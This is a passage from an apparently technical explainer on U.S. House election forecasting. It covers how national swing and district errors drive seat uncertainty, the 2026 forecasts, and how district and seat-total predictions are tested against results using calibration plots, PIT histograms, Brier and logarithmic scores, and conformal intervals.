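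Kenny and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of national swing moves 7.8 seats. A swing of one σ_β, or 2.9 points, therefore moves about 23 seats, so the national part of the variance is about 520.

The district part of the variance is much smaller. No district can contribute more than 0.25, the value for an even race, so all 435 together could contribute at most 109. The real House has many safe seats, which contribute almost nothing. If baselines near 50% are spread evenly, at the density implied by 7.8 seats per point, t errors with a scale of 0.18 and ν = 3 give a district total of about 29, or a standard deviation of 5.4 seats.

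Together, the two parts give a standard deviation of 23.4 seats, and the national swing accounts for about 95% of the variance. If the forecaster mistakenly drew a separate swing for every district, the standard deviation would be less than six seats. Kenny and colleagues show the same contrast with 255 districts from 2018, where the plotted distribution of simulated seat totals is clearly wider when the national environment is unknown than when it is fixed at its actual value.

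Heavy-tailed district errors therefore have little effect on the odds of a majority. Suppose that late in a campaign a party expects to win 240 seats, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the national vote has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table first compares the t errors with the two normal distributions used earlier (standard deviations of 0.312 and 0.204 logits), keeping responsiveness at 7.8. It then shows the effect of widening the swing distribution instead.

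| District errors | Standard deviation of the swing | Standard deviation of seats | Chance of missing a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t, ν = 3 | 1.5 points | 12.9 | 4.0% |
| Wider normal | 1.5 points | 13.1 | 4.3% |
| Narrower normal | 1.5 points | 12.6 | 3.7% |
| t, ν = 3 | 2.9 points | 23.4 | 17% |

Changing the district errors moves the odds by a few tenths of a percentage point, while going back to the historical spread of the swing quadruples the risk. The choice of district errors matters far more for the odds of an upset in a single safe seat.

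Only the swing's tails matter for the chance of a majority. If the swing in the first row has a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the chance of missing a majority falls slightly, from 4.0% to 3.5%, because a t distribution also has more small swings. But if the party expects 263 seats, the same change raises that chance from 0.02% to 0.3%. Heavy tails in the swing therefore matter most when a forecast is close to certain.

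### Centering the swing

So far the average swing has been zero, which with Kenny and colleagues' baselines means a Democratic vote of 51.5%. To compare two decades fairly, Jasny and colleagues moved the center to 50% by shifting the votes on the logit scale. Under the map drawn after the 2020 census, this 1.5-point shift lowered the expected number of Democratic seats by more than 13, from 221.7 to 208.1. A forecaster of a particular election therefore needs a good estimate of the center.

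Forecasters usually start with the generic ballot, a poll question about which party people will support for Congress, with no candidates named. They combine it with fundamentals, such as the president's approval rating and whether the election is a midterm. *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (Bendekgey 2018) describes a simple version by political scientists Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien. They use past midterms to fit a regression that predicts the national House vote from early generic-ballot polls and the president's party. For each simulated election, they draw one national vote from the regression's prediction interval, which sets the center and spread of the swing. They then shift every district by the implied amount and add a separate error to each race, which is smaller where an incumbent is running.

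A forecaster with two separate estimates can weight each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose polls put the Democrats at 53.5% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and fundamentals put them at 54.25%, with one of 3 points. The polls are four times as precise, so they get a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate is 53.65%, with a standard deviation of 1.34 points. Relative to a baseline of 51.5%, that is

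β ~ N(0.086, 0.054²)

with positive values favoring the Democrats. Republicans would then have a 77% chance in Georgia's 12th, instead of 83%. The formula assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. If both rely on polls that miss the same voters, the real uncertainty is larger.

The national vote is also an imperfect measure of β. Bendekgey points out that β should be the average swing in contested districts. If a party fields fewer candidates than last time, its national vote falls even if nobody has changed their mind. Some California races have two Democrats and no Republican, which lowers the Republican vote in the same way. Differences in turnout also matter, because districts where more people vote have more weight in the national vote, while the model weights all districts equally. Bendekgey found no reliable correction and used the national vote anyway.

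A forecast can be close on the national vote and still miss the seat count. In 2018, Bafumi and colleagues predicted that the Democrats would win 53.6% of the vote and the Republicans would lose 27 seats. The Democrats won 54.0%, and the Republicans lost about 40 seats. At around eight seats per point, the 0.4-point error in the vote explains only about three of the roughly 13 additional losses. Bendekgey attributes the miss to a swing that was not uniform.

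### How the spread shrinks before an election

A forecaster who centers the swing on polls sets its spread from the typical error of such predictions, which shrinks as the election approaches. *The Economist*'s midterm model combines the generic ballot with special-election results and presidential approval. In *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections*, Segger (2026) reports that the model's estimates of the popular vote in midterms since 1942 missed by an average of 1.4 points 190 days before the election and 0.9 points on election day.

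For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average miss, so these figures correspond to standard deviations of 1.75 and 1.1 points. At 7.8 seats per point, the national part of the uncertainty falls from about 14 seats in April to 9 in November. District errors still contribute about five seats, so they account for more than a quarter of the variance on election day, a much larger share than when the swing is unknown.

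In April 2026, six months before the election, the model gave the Democrats a 97.9% chance of winning the House. *The Economist* considered the national map almost perfectly fair, so the odds of winning the House were nearly the same as the odds of winning the popular vote. The Democrats had about 53% of decided voters. The president's party had lost an average of 1.3 points in the last 190 days of midterm campaigns since 1994, and the model allowed for some further movement of this kind. If that added half a point to the Democrats' share, they would be two standard deviations above 50%, which gives a probability of 97.7%.

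The simulations left out an important risk because they used the current district boundaries, which the newspaper expected to change as Republicans drew new maps. Its data editor gave this as the main reason for not betting on the forecast.

### The 2026 forecasts

Most public forecasts report the margin between the parties, which is twice the distance of the leading party's vote share from 50%. A seven-point lead means 53.5% of the two-party vote, and a four-point error in the margin is a two-point error in y.

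FiftyPlusOne's polling model starts from the generic ballot and adds the movement expected from past midterms. At the end of July, this adjustment added 1.7 points to a five-point Democratic lead, giving an expected lead of 6.7 points with a margin of error of about four points. The site combines this model with two others, one based on fundamentals and one on expert ratings. By election day, polls typically account for about half of a House forecast and fundamentals for 40%.

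The seat range in FiftyPlusOne's early forecast came mostly from uncertainty about the vote. Its *Election forecast* put the Democratic lead in the popular vote at 7 points, plus or minus 5, and the party's seats between 211 and 253. The 10-point range in the lead is a 5-point range in y. At 7.8 seats per point, that alone would produce a range of about 39 seats, compared with the published range of 42.

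Silver Bulletin estimates the national environment from local polls as well as the generic ballot. If a Democrat leads by two points in a state that normally votes 11 points more Republican than the country, that poll implies a national Democratic lead of 13 points. A single estimate of this kind is weak evidence, but local peculiarities tend to cancel out over many races. In early August, the model estimated a Democratic lead of about seven points. Fundamentals, mainly the president's poor approval rating, pointed to a lead of 8.5, and the model moved its forecast slightly toward that figure. The model also splits the national error into "drift", which covers changes before election day and shrinks to zero by then, and a separate allowance for polls that are wrong on the day itself.

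Both sites add errors that groups of districts share. FiftyPlusOne draws an error for the whole House and others for each region, each state, and groups of demographically similar districts. In Silver Bulletin's model, a party can do better than expected among Hispanic voters, for example, and worse in the Northeast. These errors affect the seat total less than a national error of the same size. A one-point national swing moves 7.8 seats. If four regions of equal size instead swing independently, each with a standard deviation of one point, the seat total has a standard deviation of only 3.9 seats.

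Decision Desk HQ works in the opposite order. It first calculates a win probability, P_i, for each race, using a normal distribution for the error and blending in prices from prediction markets. To get the distribution of seats, it then simulates

z_i = Φ⁻¹(P_i) + λη + e_i

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. All races share the draw η, each race has its own e_i, and λ sets the strength of the correlation between races. The party wins race i if z_i is above zero. If the variances of λη and e_i add up to one, this happens with probability P_i whatever the value of λ, so the forecaster can change the odds of a majority without changing the odds in any district.

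The Argument estimated a separate swing for each demographic group from its own monthly surveys, which it first adjusted to match an average of generic-ballot polls. Ebanks and colleagues published three versions of their LogisTiCC forecast so readers could see how much the campaign had changed the odds. The first used no polls, the second added the generic ballot, and the third added all available district and state polls.

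*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris 2026) lists several forecasters' final odds of a Democratic House. The last column converts these odds into the number of standard deviations by which the expected seat total would exceed the majority line if seat totals were normally distributed.

| Forecast | Democratic House | Standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
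| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 2.1 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 1.8 |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | 1.4–1.5 |
| Split Ticket (The Argument) | 92–93% | 1.4–1.5 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 1.0 |

If FiftyPlusOne and Decision Desk HQ had expected the same number of seats, Decision Desk HQ's forecast would have needed about twice the spread of FiftyPlusOne's. All five forecasts favored the Democrats, who won at least 258 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

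### Putting the uncertainty in the wrong term

A forecaster can have roughly the right amount of total uncertainty and still assign it to the wrong source. A month before the 2020 presidential election, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman made this criticism of FiveThirtyEight, then Silver's forecasting site, in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*. FiveThirtyEight's model gave Joe Biden about a 3% chance of winning Alabama and Donald Trump a 1% chance of winning Hawaii. It also seemed to give Biden an even chance of winning the presidency if he lost California, one of the most Democratic states. If Biden had lost California, he would almost certainly have lost badly elsewhere too.

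Morris and colleagues connected these results. If the correlation between states is too low, state errors mostly cancel in the national total, and the forecaster has to make them very large to keep the national uncertainty realistic. Suppose there are 50 states of equal size, and the national vote should have a standard deviation of three points. If the shared error has a standard deviation of two points, independent state errors must supply the remaining variance of 9 − 4 = 5. Averaging 50 errors divides their variance by 50, so each state needs a variance of 250, or a standard deviation of nearly 16 points. Errors that large would make upsets in safe states fairly common.

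Their own model for *The Economist* had the opposite problem, with high correlations and thin tails. Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of its 40,000 simulations, and he won the presidency in all 13,789. Morris and colleagues doubted that the chance of his winning Ohio but losing the presidency could be so close to zero. They advised putting any heavier tails in the national error rather than in independent state errors, because it was hard to imagine a shock large enough to flip Alabama affecting only Alabama.

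In the House, district errors cannot make up for setting the spread of the swing, σ_β, too low. If a forecaster sets σ_β at 2 points when it should be 2.9, the variance of the seat total is about 277 too low, and district errors can contribute at most 109, however heavy their tails.

The advice about tails applies only partly to districts, because scandals and late withdrawals cause isolated upsets there. Heavy-tailed district errors also change what a surprising result implies about other races. If a party loses a district where its baseline is 80%, normal district errors (standard deviation 0.312) move the best estimate of the national swing against it to 4.5 points, or about 35 seats. With t errors, the estimate moves by only 0.7 points, or between five and six seats, because a local accident is a much more likely explanation. The smaller adjustment is usually more sensible on election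 night.

Choosing the tails of the national swing is harder because there have been so few elections to estimate them from. FiftyPlusOne fits its model of forecast errors with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of past election cycles used for training, about ten. This gives errors of more than three standard deviations a probability of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution. Silver Bulletin made its tails lighter for 2026 because more elections had passed without an enormous surprise. In a lopsided year, the choice of tails can change a forecaster's published odds from 99% to 99.9%.

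## Testing district predictions against results

A House election gives forecasters up to 435 results to compare with their odds. They can test a district forecast as a win probability, as an interval for the vote share, or as a complete distribution. These tests detect different mistakes, and a model with the wrong district error can still pass the most common test.

### Reliability plots

A reliability plot shows how well a model is calibrated. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins by probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots one dot per bin. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average forecast, and the vertical axis shows the share of its events that happened. A well-calibrated model has dots near the 45-degree line. If events given 90% happen 75% of the time and events given 10% happen 25% of the time, the dots rise less steeply than that line and the model is overconfident.

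Some scatter is normal. In a bin of 50 independent races with a 70% forecast, the observed frequency has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a dot at 60% is not strong evidence of miscalibration. The end bins need more care because a bin that runs from 90% to 100% mixes ordinary favorites with near-certainties, and can't show whether the most confident forecasts were justified.

The pattern in the plot also depends on whose chances the analyst plots. A national swing that the forecaster missed produces more upsets than expected in seats leaning toward one party and fewer in seats leaning toward the other. These errors largely cancel if the plot shows the favorite's chances. If it shows the Democrat's chances in every district, a missed swing toward the Democrats puts nearly all the dots above the line.

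### Coverage at several levels

Coverage at a single level is weak evidence about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose district errors follow the t distribution from earlier examples (scale 0.18, ν = 3), but a forecaster who knows the national swing models them with a normal distribution. The table shows how often results would fall inside the forecaster's intervals.

| Coverage promised | Wider normal (standard deviation 0.312) | Narrower normal (0.204) |
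| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 67.3% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 75.8% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 93.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.3% | 97.8% |

The wider normal distribution appears very well calibrated at 95%, the level forecasters most often report, so a forecaster who checked only that level would see no reason to reject it. But its 50% intervals are much too wide, and results fall outside its 99.99% intervals 67 times as often as they should.

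### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, covers all levels at once. For each race, the analyst calculates the share of simulated results that are below the real one:

u_it = F_it(y_it)

where F_it is the forecast's cumulative distribution. If the party did better than in 83% of the simulations, u_it is 0.83. When the forecast distributions are right, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a histogram of the values is flat. A U shape means the forecasts were too narrow, a hump means they were too wide, and a slope means they were too low or too high for the party.

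Using only ten bins can hide heavy tails. If the results follow the t distribution but the forecaster uses the wider normal, the first five bins hold 5.7%, 6.4%, 9.5%, 13.0% and 15.5% of the results, and the other five mirror them. This hump makes the forecasts look too wide everywhere. But the outermost half-percent at each end holds 1.05% of the results, about twice its proper share, so the forecasts' tails are too thin. An analyst would need much finer bins at the ends to see this.

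An unexpected national swing tilts the histogram for that year. An analyst can examine the district error separately by estimating the swing from the results, subtracting it, and recalculating the values. This checks the shape of the district error but does not test the forecast, because nobody knew the swing in advance.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

Scores reduce each forecast to one number, which makes models easier to compare. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better for both.

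| Favorite's stated chance | Brier if favorite wins | Brier if favorite loses | Log if favorite wins | Log if favorite loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Suppose a forecaster gives three favorites 60%, 90% and 90% chances of winning, and only the first loses. The average Brier score is (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or 0.13, and the average logarithmic score is (0.92 + 0.11 + 0.11)/3, or 0.38.

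Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from forecasting 70% and 0.25 from forecasting 90%. The expected logarithmic scores are 0.61 and 0.76, respectively.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a near-certain favorite loses. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so raising the losing favorite's forecast chance from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.02. The same change adds 4.6 to the logarithmic score, as does every further hundredfold cut in the underdog's forecast chance. If a forecast of exactly 100% is wrong, its logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the average across all forecasts.

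The choice of score therefore matters when judging heavy tails. At a baseline of 80%, the t distribution gave the underdog a 0.23% chance and the wider normal gave 0.0004%. After an upset, their Brier scores are 0.995 and 1.000, but their logarithmic scores are 6.1 and 12.4. Upsets are so rare in such seats that, if the t distribution is right, its expected Brier advantage is only 0.000005 per race. In a seat with a baseline of 56.1%, the advantage is 0.007, more than a thousand times as large, so comparing models by Brier score mostly tests how well they predict close races.

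The logarithmic score also works for vote shares, using the height of the forecast's density curve at the actual result instead of a probability. On the logit scale, the correct t distribution beats the wider normal by an average of 0.19 per race. When the score uses only the winners, the advantage is about 0.02 at a baseline of 56.1%. It takes far fewer races to distinguish between error distributions with vote shares because even a safe seat provides an error to measure.

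### The test on 10,778 House races

The largest published test of heavy-tailed district errors is the test of LogisTiCC. Ebanks and colleagues have replaced their 2023 paper with *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress*, which is the source of the results here unless otherwise noted. Its data cover 14,710 House races from 1954 to 2020. The researchers forecast 10,778 of them, in 27 elections, without using results from the election they were predicting. They made the same forecasts with the standard normal model and compared the two models using calibration plots and coverage rather than scores.

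The first test grouped races by predicted Democratic vote share and compared the average prediction in each group with the average result. Both LogisTiCC and the normal model did well, although LogisTiCC was closer in all but one group. The normal model had a systematic bias near 50%, where its absolute error was 3.3 points larger than LogisTiCC's, a difference that can easily change the predicted winner of a close race.

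The difference was larger for the probability of a competitive race, meaning one in which the Democrat gets between 45% and 55% of the vote. LogisTiCC's predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. Among races that the normal model gave a 45%, 55% or 65% chance of being competitive, less than 35% were.

LogisTiCC's 95% intervals contained 95.1% of the district results on average, and coverage was close to 95% throughout the period. The normal model's coverage was far from 95% in all but a few years, and almost always too low.

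The last district-level test used 99.99% intervals. The researchers took this threshold from Enlightenment writers, who thought people could ignore a risk below one in 10,000 because they already ignored a similar risk of dying that day. About one of the 10,778 results should have fallen outside these intervals. Fifty-eight did under the normal model and none did under LogisTiCC.

The 58 surprises were unevenly spread across the years. The highest count in one year was ten, and the published odds for individual years imply that this happened twice. If surprises had occurred independently across races, at the average rate of about two per election, a year with ten or more would occur about once in 12,000 elections. The normal model therefore performed badly in particular years as well as in particular districts, and independent heavy-tailed errors with a constant distribution cannot explain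 the bad years.

### Are LogisTiCC's tails too wide?

On its own, the absence of surprises is weak evidence that LogisTiCC's intervals are wider than they need to be. If the model were correct, an average of 1.08 results would fall outside the intervals, and if races were also independent, there would be a 34% chance of none. In Ebanks and colleagues' 2023 version, the normal model had 61 surprises and LogisTiCC had one, in 1996. Neither zero nor one would be unusual for a correct model. Zero surprises could also occur if the intervals were too narrow, with a 4% chance if the true rate were three in 10,000.

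The width of the intervals is a better reason for suspicion. For the calm decades at the beginning and end of the period, LogisTiCC's estimates roughly match a t distribution with a scale of 0.21 and ν = 3. In an evenly matched district, even without a national swing, the 99.99% interval would run from 0.3% of the vote to 99.7%. For the volatile decades, a scale of 0.36 and ν = 6 are roughly right, and the interval would run from 4% to 96%.

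Almost no contest between a Democrat and a Republican ends outside those ranges. The t distribution with ν = 3 probably overstates the chance of such extreme results, but this matters little in practice because a forecaster rarely needs the odds of a major-party candidate getting 0.3% of the vote. However, it made the 99.99% test much easier for LogisTiCC to pass than for the normal model.

Intervals of 99% and 99.9% would be more informative, since a correct model should miss about 108 results at 99% and 11 at 99.9%. The researchers do report coverage at 95%, and LogisTiCC's intervals show no sign of being too wide at that level. Their average coverage implies about 528 misses, compared with the 539 expected.

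### Comparison with conformal intervals

The researchers also compared LogisTiCC with conformal intervals, which are based on the sizes of past errors and don't assume that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a forecaster has made 19 predictions, and the largest error was nine points. The conformal interval for the next race is the prediction plus or minus nine points. If the next race is like the previous ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has a one in 20 chance of being the largest and falling outside the interval, so coverage is 95%. With 1,999 past errors, the forecaster would use the 1,900th smallest to get the same coverage.

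The method requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Elections meet this condition only approximately, because a national swing moves all of a year's errors together. The intervals may have the right coverage over many elections but contain too few of the results in a wave year.

In the House data, the coverage of the conformal intervals varied around 95% from year to year, and LogisTiCC's intervals did about equally well. The researchers conclude that this result supports their distributional assumptions. It is good evidence that LogisTiCC's 95% intervals have about the right width, but weaker evidence for the t distribution, because a 95% interval from a normal distribution with the same variance would cover 95.7% of t errors with ν = 3.

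Conformal intervals can't replace LogisTiCC for estimating extreme odds, because a 99.99% conformal interval needs at least 9,999 past errors. LogisTiCC can calculate a 99.99% interval from far fewer races because it assumes a shape for the tails. The same simulations can also produce a win probability or the odds of a majority.

### How much the t error contributes

LogisTiCC's national swing, logit scale and joint estimation of a decade's elections could also have improved the forecasts, so the gap between 58 surprises and none is weaker evidence for heavy-tailed errors than it looks.

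Of the 10,778 results, 58 fell outside the 99.99% intervals. Heavy tails alone could account for that many, so it is difficult to tell the causes apart. If district errors follow a t distribution and the forecaster uses a normal distribution with the same variance, about 72 results should fall outside the intervals when ν = 3, and about 33 when ν = 6.

Leaving out a national swing could also explain the surprises. If district errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, and the omitted swing has the same standard deviation, the expected number of surprises is 64. But this explanation depends on fairly small district errors. If their standard deviation is 0.36, as implied by a t distribution with a scale of 0.21 and ν = 3, leaving out the swing produces only about seven surprises. Heavy tails are therefore the more likely source of most of the 58, though the concentration of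 surprises in two elections suggests that another cause also contributed.

Thin tails alone don't explain the normal model's results on the other tests. If they had been its only problem, its 95% coverage would have been about right, and it would have understated the probability of competitive races instead of overstating it. If the prediction is centered on 50%, a 65% chance of finishing within five points of an even split implies a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, while the true frequency of 35% implies about 11. Adding a national swing with a standard deviation of five points raises the smaller figure only to 7.3, so a missing swing can't fully explain the failure either. The normal model's biased predictions near 50% probably contributed, as did coefficients estimated from a single year.

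In the supplement to the 2023 paper, Ebanks and colleagues report that LogisTiCC's 95% intervals for districts were also wider than the normal model's, by 42% on average and most often by about 25%. Widening the normal model's intervals by the same amount would have improved its coverage without changing the shape of the error distribution.

The supplement includes an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a model to see how much worse it performs. The study measures coverage only for the House's median seat. The party that wins that seat has a majority.

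| Model | Elections in which the 95% interval contained the median seat's vote |
| --- | --- |
| Standard normal model | 25% |
| t error on the logit scale, without the national swing or stable coefficients | 40% |
| Normal error, with the national swing and stable coefficients | 64% |
| Full LogisTiCC | 100% |

Over 27 elections, adding the t error alone raised the number of successes from about 7 to about 11. Adding the national swing and stable coefficients without the t error raised it to about 17. The model covered every election only when it included all three.

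Ebanks and colleagues say they remove each component in turn, but in the published comparisons they remove the national swing and the stable coefficients together. The step from 25% to 40% also combines two changes, from vote shares to logits and from a normal error to a t-distributed one. Heavy-tailed district errors barely change the odds of a majority, so the median seat is a poor place to look for their effect.

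Ebanks and colleagues came closest to a direct district-level comparison when they tried a normal error on the logit scale and rejected it, but they give no coverage figures for it. They rejected it partly because it could not match a concentration of nearly 60% in the 1980s, a figure that conflicts with the 40% their main paper gives for that decade.

A cleaner test would change only LogisTiCC's district error, from a t distribution to a normal, and refit the model to re-estimate the standard deviation. In brms, this mainly means replacing "student" with "gaussian" in the error specification. The analyst could then compare the two versions' district coverage at several levels and their logarithmic scores for the vote shares. Until someone publishes such a comparison, we have good reason to think that heavy tails improve the estimated odds of extreme district results, but we don't know by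 how much.

### Many races, few elections

The 10,778 races provide much less information than the same number of independent tests, because all the races in an election share a national swing. In 100 districts like Georgia's 12th, where Republicans have an 83% chance of winning, they would lose about 17 on average, but only about seven if a national swing of one standard deviation favored them and about 26 if it favored the Democrats.

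If the races were independent, the standard deviation of the number of losses would be 3.7. The shared swing raises it to about 10.4, so the 100 races provide about as much information as 13 independent ones would. Even a good model could have 30 upsets in one year, and anyone who treated the races as independent would think it had failed badly.

The solution is to treat each election as one observation. The analyst calculates coverage separately for each election and averages the figures. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation across elections divided by the square root of the number of elections. For example, suppose a model's 95% intervals cover 97%, 96%, 89%, 96% and 97% of the results in five elections with 400 races each. The average is 95%. The standard deviation is 3.4 points, so the standard error is 3.4/√5, or 1.5 points. Treating all 2,000 races as independent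 would give a standard error of 0.5 points.

With only five elections, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true coverage extends about four points in either direction. The third election also deserves a closer look, since its 89% coverage could mean that the forecaster missed an unusual swing or that district errors were larger that year.

The same method works for comparing two models. The analyst subtracts one model's average score from the other's in each election, then analyzes the differences, of which the House data provide 27. This removes much of the noise, because an election that is hard to predict for one model is usually hard for the other. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, should also draw whole elections instead of individual races. Drawing whole elections is still only approximate when each election's result is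 a covariate in the next forecast, because a surprise in one election can then affect the scores for both.

### Errors that cancel

Pooling races can also hide mistakes unrelated to the national swing. Suppose there is no national swing and the t distribution with ν = 3 is right, but a forecaster uses the wider normal. Over several elections, the forecaster predicts 100 races with a favorite's baseline of 56.1% and 1,430 with a baseline of 70%.

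| Favorite's baseline | Races | Upsets predicted by the normal | Upsets expected under the t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56.1% | 100 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| 70% | 1,430 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| Total | 1,530 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

The total number of upsets matches exactly, but the normal distribution predicts over 60% too many in close seats and barely a third of the right number in safe ones. Analysts should therefore check safe and close seats separately, classifying them by baselines or predictions made before the election. Sorting races by their final margins would put upsets in safe seats among the close races and make safe seats look more predictable than they were.

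Forecasters often publish figures pooled across seats and elections. FiftyPlusOne says its forecasts are well calibrated for individual seats and reports that favorites lost in 83 of 2,129 out-of-sample House and Senate forecasts. For the House alone, its favorites won 96.2% of 1,959 races from 2016 to 2024. These figures measure accuracy, which is high in any model that correctly identifies the many safe seats. To check calibration, a reader would have to add up the underdogs' forecast chances of winning and compare the total with 83, then repeat the comparison separately for safe and close seats in each election.

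## Testing seat counts and majority probabilities

A House election gives forecasters hundreds of district results to check, but only one seat total and one majority. The 27 elections used to test LogisTiCC provided 10,778 district results but only 27 seat totals. Commercial forecasters usually have fewer elections to test on. FiftyPlusOne ran its 2026 model on every federal election from 2012 to 2024, using only the information available at the time. That period included seven contests for the House majority.

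### What 10 or 20 elections can show

Suppose a forecaster publishes 90% intervals for a party's seat total, but they contain the result only 80% of the time. The table shows how often these intervals, and intervals that do contain the result 90% of the time, would produce a reassuring record.

| Record | True coverage 90% | True coverage 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 9 hits in 10 elections | 74% | 38% |
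| At least 18 hits in 20 elections | 68% | 21% |

After ten elections, 90% intervals that actually cover only 80% of results still look fine more than a third of the time. A formal test with at most a 5% risk of rejecting accurate intervals would reject only if six or fewer of the ten results fell inside them, which happens just 12% of the time when coverage is 80%. With 20 elections, the test would detect the bad intervals 37% of the time. Detecting them 80% of the time would take about 70 elections, or 140 years.

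Large failures are much easier to detect. Intervals that cover only half the results would fail the same ten-election test 83% of the time.

### The median-seat test

*How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* tested LogisTiCC against the standard normal model on 27 elections. For each election, the researchers fitted both models to the data from the other years and calculated a 95% interval for the Democratic vote share in the median seat, which decides the majority. A well-calibrated model's intervals should miss the actual share in about 1.3 of the 27 elections. The normal model's intervals missed it in 20, and LogisTiCC's missed it in none.

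Bad luck is unlikely to explain the 20 misses. Even if the normal model's intervals had a true coverage of 50%, the probability of 20 or more misses would be only 1%.

The most likely reason the normal model's intervals are too narrow is that it leaves out the national swing. Its district errors are independent, so they mostly cancel in the median seat. Figures from earlier sections give a rough estimate of the effect. District errors alone give the seat total a standard deviation of about 5.4 seats, and a point of the vote is worth 7.8 seats, so these errors move the median seat's vote by only about 0.7 points. A 95% interval based on them would extend 1.4 points in each direction. The national swing has a standard deviation of 2.9 points in Kenny and colleagues' fit and 5 points in LogisTiCC. With swings of those sizes, the narrow intervals would miss about 18 or 21 of the 27 elections,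 and the actual number of misses is between the two.

The researchers also blame the independence assumption, and their ablation study supports this. Adding the swing and stable coefficients to the normal model raised the number of elections covered from about 7 to about 17. The remaining ten or so misses are puzzling because the shape of the district error should barely affect the median seat. Perhaps a few outlying districts distort the coefficients in a normal fit, which would shift the forecasts for all the others.

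LogisTiCC's record of no misses in 27 elections is much weaker evidence than the normal model's bad record. Intervals with exactly 95% coverage would produce no misses 25% of the time. Intervals that are too wide, with 99% coverage, would do so 76% of the time, so the record is about three times as likely with them as with exactly calibrated ones. The record is reasonably consistent with any true coverage above about 90%.

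Some evidence suggests the intervals are too wide. The earlier comparison of the two fits suggested that swings between consecutive elections have a standard deviation of about 0.15 logits, while LogisTiCC's estimate is 0.2. If 0.15 is right, LogisTiCC's 95% intervals for the national part of the forecast cover about 99%. Ebanks and colleagues warn on their 2026 forecast website that if a model makes no mistakes, its probabilities were underconfident. But with only 1.3 misses expected, 27 elections are too few to tell whether the intervals are too wide.

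### Separating the vote from the seats

A forecast of the seat total can fail because it gets the national vote wrong or because it converts votes into seats badly. To separate the two in their check on the 2018 election, Kenny and colleagues predicted how many of 255 contested seats the Democrats would win, first with the national environment unknown and then with the swing set to its actual value. The actual number of seats fell well within the predicted range.

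The first version is hard to fail because its intervals are so wide. When the swing is unknown, their model gives a standard deviation of about 23 seats for the whole House, so a 95% interval is about 90 seats wide. Fixing the swing reduces the width to about 20 seats, which makes the second version a much stricter test of the conversion from votes to seats. It doesn't test how well the model predicts a swing, because the analysts supplied the swing.

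Kenny and colleagues caution that the predictions are not fully out of sample, since they used the 2018 results in estimating σ_β, σ_ε and ν. For further support, they cite Ebanks and colleagues' finding that heavy-tailed errors and stochastic uniform swing together give well-calibrated predictions. But Ebanks and colleagues tested a model with incumbency and past House votes as covariates, which Kenny and colleagues' model lacks.

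The same separation works for any forecast that links seats to votes. Let f(v) be the number of seats the model expects at national vote v. If the forecaster predicted a vote of v̂, the real vote was v, and the party won S seats, the error is

S − f(v̂) = [f(v) − f(v̂)] + [S − f(v)]

The first bracket is the error from the national forecast, and the second is the conversion error. An analyst can compare the first with the forecaster's stated uncertainty about the vote, multiplied by the seats gained per point. The analyst can compare the second with the spread of seats when the swing is known, which is about 5.4 seats if district errors are independent.

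In 2018, Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien's forecast missed 13 Republican losses. Their small error on the national vote explained only about three of these, which leaves an error of about ten seats from converting votes to seats. That is nearly two standard deviations, so their conversion came close to failing the test, while their national vote forecast passed easily.

The two errors can also cancel and make a weak method look good. Bendekgey compares several forecasts of that year's Republican losses, which came to 39 or 40 seats. *The Economist* predicted 36 and FiveThirtyEight 39. Michael Lewis-Beck and Charles Tien predicted 44 by averaging a forecast from a regression on income growth and presidential approval with one from expert ratings of individual races. The regression alone gave 30, so the ratings must have implied about 58. The average missed by only four or five seats because the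 regression was about ten too low and the ratings about 18 too high.

FiveThirtyEight's near-perfect total is not strong evidence either. The central prediction of a good forecast with a standard deviation of 13 seats will be within one seat of the result only about 9% of the time. Bendekgey notes that after the 2014 midterms, one academic team said its own close forecast had required some luck.

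With so few elections, a single failure can also lead a forecaster to change the method. James Campbell predicts losses from the number of seats that experts rate as "in trouble". His model did badly in 2016, so he narrowed the definition to toss-ups or worse, dropping seats that leaned toward the party holding them. The new version predicted 44 Republican losses in 2018, whereas Bendekgey's reconstruction of the old one predicted 68. The change clearly helped, but the model's earlier record is now weak evidence of the new version's accuracy.

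### The ranked probability score

Testing only the majority wastes much of the information in a seat total. A party that wins 219 seats and one that wins 270 both have a majority, but they are very different results for a forecaster who expected 220. The ranked probability score uses the whole distribution:

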